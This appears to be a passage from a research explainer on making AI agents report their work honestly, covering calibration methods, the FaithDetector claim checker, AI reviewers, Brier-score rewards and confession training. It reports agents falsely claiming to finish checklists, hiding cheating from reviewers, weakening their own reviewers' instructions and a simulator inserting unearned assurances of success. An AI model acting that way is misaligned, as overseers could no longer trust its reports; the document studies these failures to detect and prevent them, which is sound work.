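Here *x* is the list of 48 numbers, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from past runs with known outcomes.

| Questions | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, new method | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
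| GPQA (advanced science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the estimates became far more realistic but only slightly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, because the method mostly lowered the estimates for right and wrong answers alike. A user choosing which answers to check would benefit more from the method on the other two sets.

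The learned formula can fail on unfamiliar work. A version trained on SimpleQA had a calibration error of 0.304 on GPQA, three times that of a version trained on GPQA itself. A version trained on seven question sets did well on an eighth, GAIA, which tests general assistants. It had a calibration error of 0.118, lower than that of a version trained on GAIA, but was worse at separating successes from failures.

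None of the eight sets consists of debugging tasks, so a team would probably have to train the formula on its own agent's record. The team would also need token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

### Checking each claim against the record

FaithDetector checks an agent's report for false statements, regardless of the agent's confidence. Yang and colleagues built it on GPT-6 Astra, guided by their four categories of unsupported claim. It receives a final report and the transcript up to that point, splits the report into claims, and compares each claim with the recorded actions and results. It quotes the passage and the evidence for every verdict.

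In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page. The saved code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch, but GPT-6 Astra missed it when Yang and colleagues simply asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims.

Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims (its *recall*), and 91% of its alarms were justified (its *precision*). The simple question had 60% recall and 79% precision.

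These percentages imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught roughly 420 of them and raised about 42 false alarms, or one for every ten reports. The simple question caught about 290 and raised nearly 80 false alarms.

In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged an agent's report that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The file had not existed before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. Too many false alarms like this would push agents towards pointless checks.

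Like any comparison with the transcript, this one misses bad work that the agent describes accurately. The test reports also came from the same collection as the cases the four categories were based on, so the detector may do worse on other companies' work.

Yang and colleagues turn their categories into questions that a human reviewer can ask. For a claim of success, the reviewer asks which outcome the agent established and under what conditions. For a test result, the reviewer asks whether the test was run on the version under review. For a diagnosis, the reviewer asks which observation distinguishes the stated cause from the other possible causes.

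They also suggest that agents state in their reports which version a claim concerns, how they checked it and what remains unverified.

### What AI reviewers miss

A more common safeguard is to have a second agent review the first one's work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that this helped, especially on fairly simple tasks and when he told the reviewer not to trust existing descriptions of the work. He also reports four limits of this approach.

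An agent that launches its own reviewer sometimes gives it instructions that make the review much milder. Reviewers also tend to miss cheating unless someone tells them to look for it and describes the kind to expect.

An agent's write-up can still persuade a reviewer. Greenblatt occasionally saw this happen even when he had told the reviewer to look for exactly the kind of cheating the agent had done. A reviewer's rating can be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheat and exaggerate accomplish less but look better.

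In one project, several agents worked on the same problem in parallel, and Greenblatt asked another agent to merge their approaches. One approach scored high because of blatant cheating. The merging agent included that approach and described the differences without clearly mentioning the cheating. When he asked, it immediately said there had been some cheating.

These are one user's observations of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and he gives no rates for most of them. They fit the results for patch reviewers, who were overconfident about tidy code and gave lower estimates when told to find bugs. A reviewer that receives only a write-up also lacks the evidence needed to contradict it. The remedy is to give the reviewer the transcript and a specific list of things to verify, and to have someone other than the reviewed agent write the reviewer's instructions.

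Greenblatt combined reviewers with the exit checklist, which his agents sometimes falsely claimed to have completed. He had to close several loopholes. Agents would fix a problem found at one step and skip the remaining steps, so he made them restart the checklist. Having a budget also gave them a reason to stop early.

The final arrangement mostly worked, but it slowed the agents down and added bloat. With Opus 4.6, Greenblatt came to think that a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the agent spent so long on unproductive steps. Doctors' checklists also have a weak record. He settled on a shorter list, with a separate agent to review the work and a fresh one to finish whatever was missing.

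### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training could make some of these checks less necessary. All-or-nothing grading never gives credit for admitting doubt, so *Beyond Binary Rewards* changes the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer.

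Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right. If it says so, a correct answer earns 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 and a wrong one costs 0.3² = 0.09. The average is

0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09

If it claims 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one costs 0.81:

0.3 × 0.99 − 0.7 × 0.81 = −0.27

For any true chance *p* of being right, the model's average score is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². This is highest when the model states *q* = *p*, which gives a score of *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also scores higher by finding the answer most likely to be right.

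The choice of penalty matters because a model could avoid the confidence penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Under this reward, that scores 0, which is less than the 0.09 for an honest attempt. With a logarithmic penalty, another standard measure of confidence, the honest attempt would average about −0.31, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

The Brier version also makes a weak model less likely to learn to stop answering, which can happen with fixed penalties for wrong answers. If the model reports its confidence accurately, its average score for answering is never below zero, though it is only 0.01 when the model has a 10% chance of being right.

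The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar questions | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
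| All-or-nothing reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On six other sets of questions, the error was still 0.21, which is less than half the error after ordinary training but too high to take the model's stated confidence literally. A team would still need to check the model's calibration on the team's own kind of work.

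Later methods change what the reward measures. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the Brier reward with one based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score but also uses the confidence the model expresses while still reasoning.

These rewards require a grader that can check whether the answer was right, but for a diagnosis in a live system, the true cause may never be found. The reward also applies to a single number, so a model could learn to state 40% confidence and still write "verified" in the sentence before.

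### Training models to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI published a method for training models to report honestly on their own conduct. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how the model first gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession, which is rewarded for honesty regardless of how well the model did the task. The trained models rarely failed to confess when they had misbehaved.

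Rewarding the report and the confession separately matters because a model can otherwise lose points for being honest. Suppose an agent skipped a load test, and a grader gives 0.8 to a report that hides this and 0.6 to one that admits it (the numbers are invented). With a single score, the agent gains 0.2 by hiding it. With a separate confession, it can keep the 0.8 and earn another reward for telling the truth afterwards. The agent still has a reason to write a misleading main report, though, so the user is better off only if the confession reaches them.

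Greenblatt's agents usually admitted an omission when he asked whether they had finished, which suggests that agents often have the information they need to confess. But a main agent can't confess that its subagents skipped a file if it doesn't know they did. A model that rarely fails to confess misbehaviour may also still confess to things it didn't do, and frequent false confessions would waste the user's time.

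*Split Personality Training* also describes a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then became more likely to admit hidden objectives in quite different tests. This is encouraging for debugging, because nobody can write a training example for every kind of omission.

OpenAI's method trains the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work, so the training could in theory make the model worse at its tasks. Split personality training avoids this by putting an honest second persona in a small set of extra weights, which stay switched off while the main model works. Training them therefore can't change how the model behaves during the task, but it also can't make the model's own report more honest.

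A developer could also train a model directly against a detector such as FaithDetector. Yang and colleagues warn that this might teach the model to evade the detector, just as a simulator called Qwen-AgentWorld learned to insert assurances of success that raised its scores but not its accuracy. They propose a test in which a grader sees the same work with an overstated report, an accurate one and one that hedges everything. The work should get the same score each time, and only the accurate report should get full marks for reporting. The test includes the hedged report because a grader that only penalises false claims will favour agents that say very little.

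### What the methods cost

The methods used during the search have the clearest prices.

| Method | Cost without it | Cost with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution Investigator Agent | No questions to the user | 5.2 questions | Score rises from 67.3 to 79.2 |
| DIAGGUARD, 400 incidents | 177,000 tokens, $0.09 | 319,000 tokens, $0.16 | Accuracy rises from 43.5% to 52.5% |
| Explanations over Graphs, GPT-5.1 | 0.8 million input tokens | 1.8 million | F1 rises from 8.6 to 86.1 |
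| Explanations over Graphs, Gemini 3 Flash | 5.4 million input tokens | 3.4 million | F1 rises from 74.3 to 92.1 |
| Vehicle-software system | $0.94 | $8.69 | Faulty file found in 10 cases instead of 8 |

DIAGGUARD cost seven cents more per incident and produced nine more correct diagnoses per hundred incidents, or about 78 cents per additional correct diagnosis. The Grounder alone produced half of that gain for one extra cent per incident. The vehicle system cost roughly $47 for each additional file found, and its cost per incident would have more than doubled if every analyst had searched the recordings separately, as in an earlier version. If the gain is real, even $47 is little compared with the cost of an engineer's day.

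The user's time can matter more than the number of tokens used. Ten technically trained people tried the Solution Investigator Agent on their own problems. They rated its time efficiency 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for an immediate answer, but preferred it overall by 4.5 to 3.0. They also trusted its solutions more, which is a benefit only if the solutions deserved that trust, and the ratings don't measure whether they did.

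The main burden of claim checking is reading the alarms. FaithDetector raised about 460 alarms on 409 reports. If each alarm takes five minutes to read, an invented but plausible figure, a reader would spend just under six minutes per report, including about half a minute on false alarms. Challenging a false claim later took an average of 12.7 minutes of agent time and several more messages from the user.

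Calibrated rewards and confession training place little burden on the user once the model is in service. They do require additional training runs from the developer, and they may reduce the model's accuracy.

### A sample report

The report below is an illustration, not a tested method. It shows what the checkout agent could have written after it raised the memory allowance, restarted the service and sent one test payment.

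| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Done | Doubled the checkout service's memory allowance, restarted the service and sent one test payment. |
| Observed | Customers' payments timed out after 30 seconds. Memory use was at 91% of the allowance before the restart. The test payment went through in 0.2 seconds. |
| Inferred | A shortage of memory may have caused the timeouts. No test has confirmed this. |
| Alternatives that remain | Requests waiting for a free database connection would also fill the memory, and so would requests held up by an intermittent network fault. The restart cleared all waiting requests, so the test payment rules out neither. |
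| Deciding test | Cancel a test payment midway and count the open database connections before and after. If the count stays one higher, the code is failing to return connections. If it doesn't, check the network and the connection queue the next time payments slow down, before restarting. |
| Status | Payments are working now. The timeouts may return. |

A tool like FaithDetector could check the first two rows against the transcript. The next two rows depend on judgement, and a reviewer can challenge them without first working out which statements were guesses. The report gives no percentage for the memory theory because agents often inflate such figures, and a record of the agent's past diagnoses would be more useful to the owner.

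The agent should hedge only where it has a reason to. It read the 91% directly from the list of processes, so that figure needs no "probably". If the agent had already run the deciding test and seen the count stay one higher, it should say that the code leaks connections and leave out the list of alternatives. If it listed alternatives even then, the owner would soon learn to skip that row.

The test takes a couple of minutes. In the original example, the owner found out the diagnosis was wrong when the timeouts came back four hours later.
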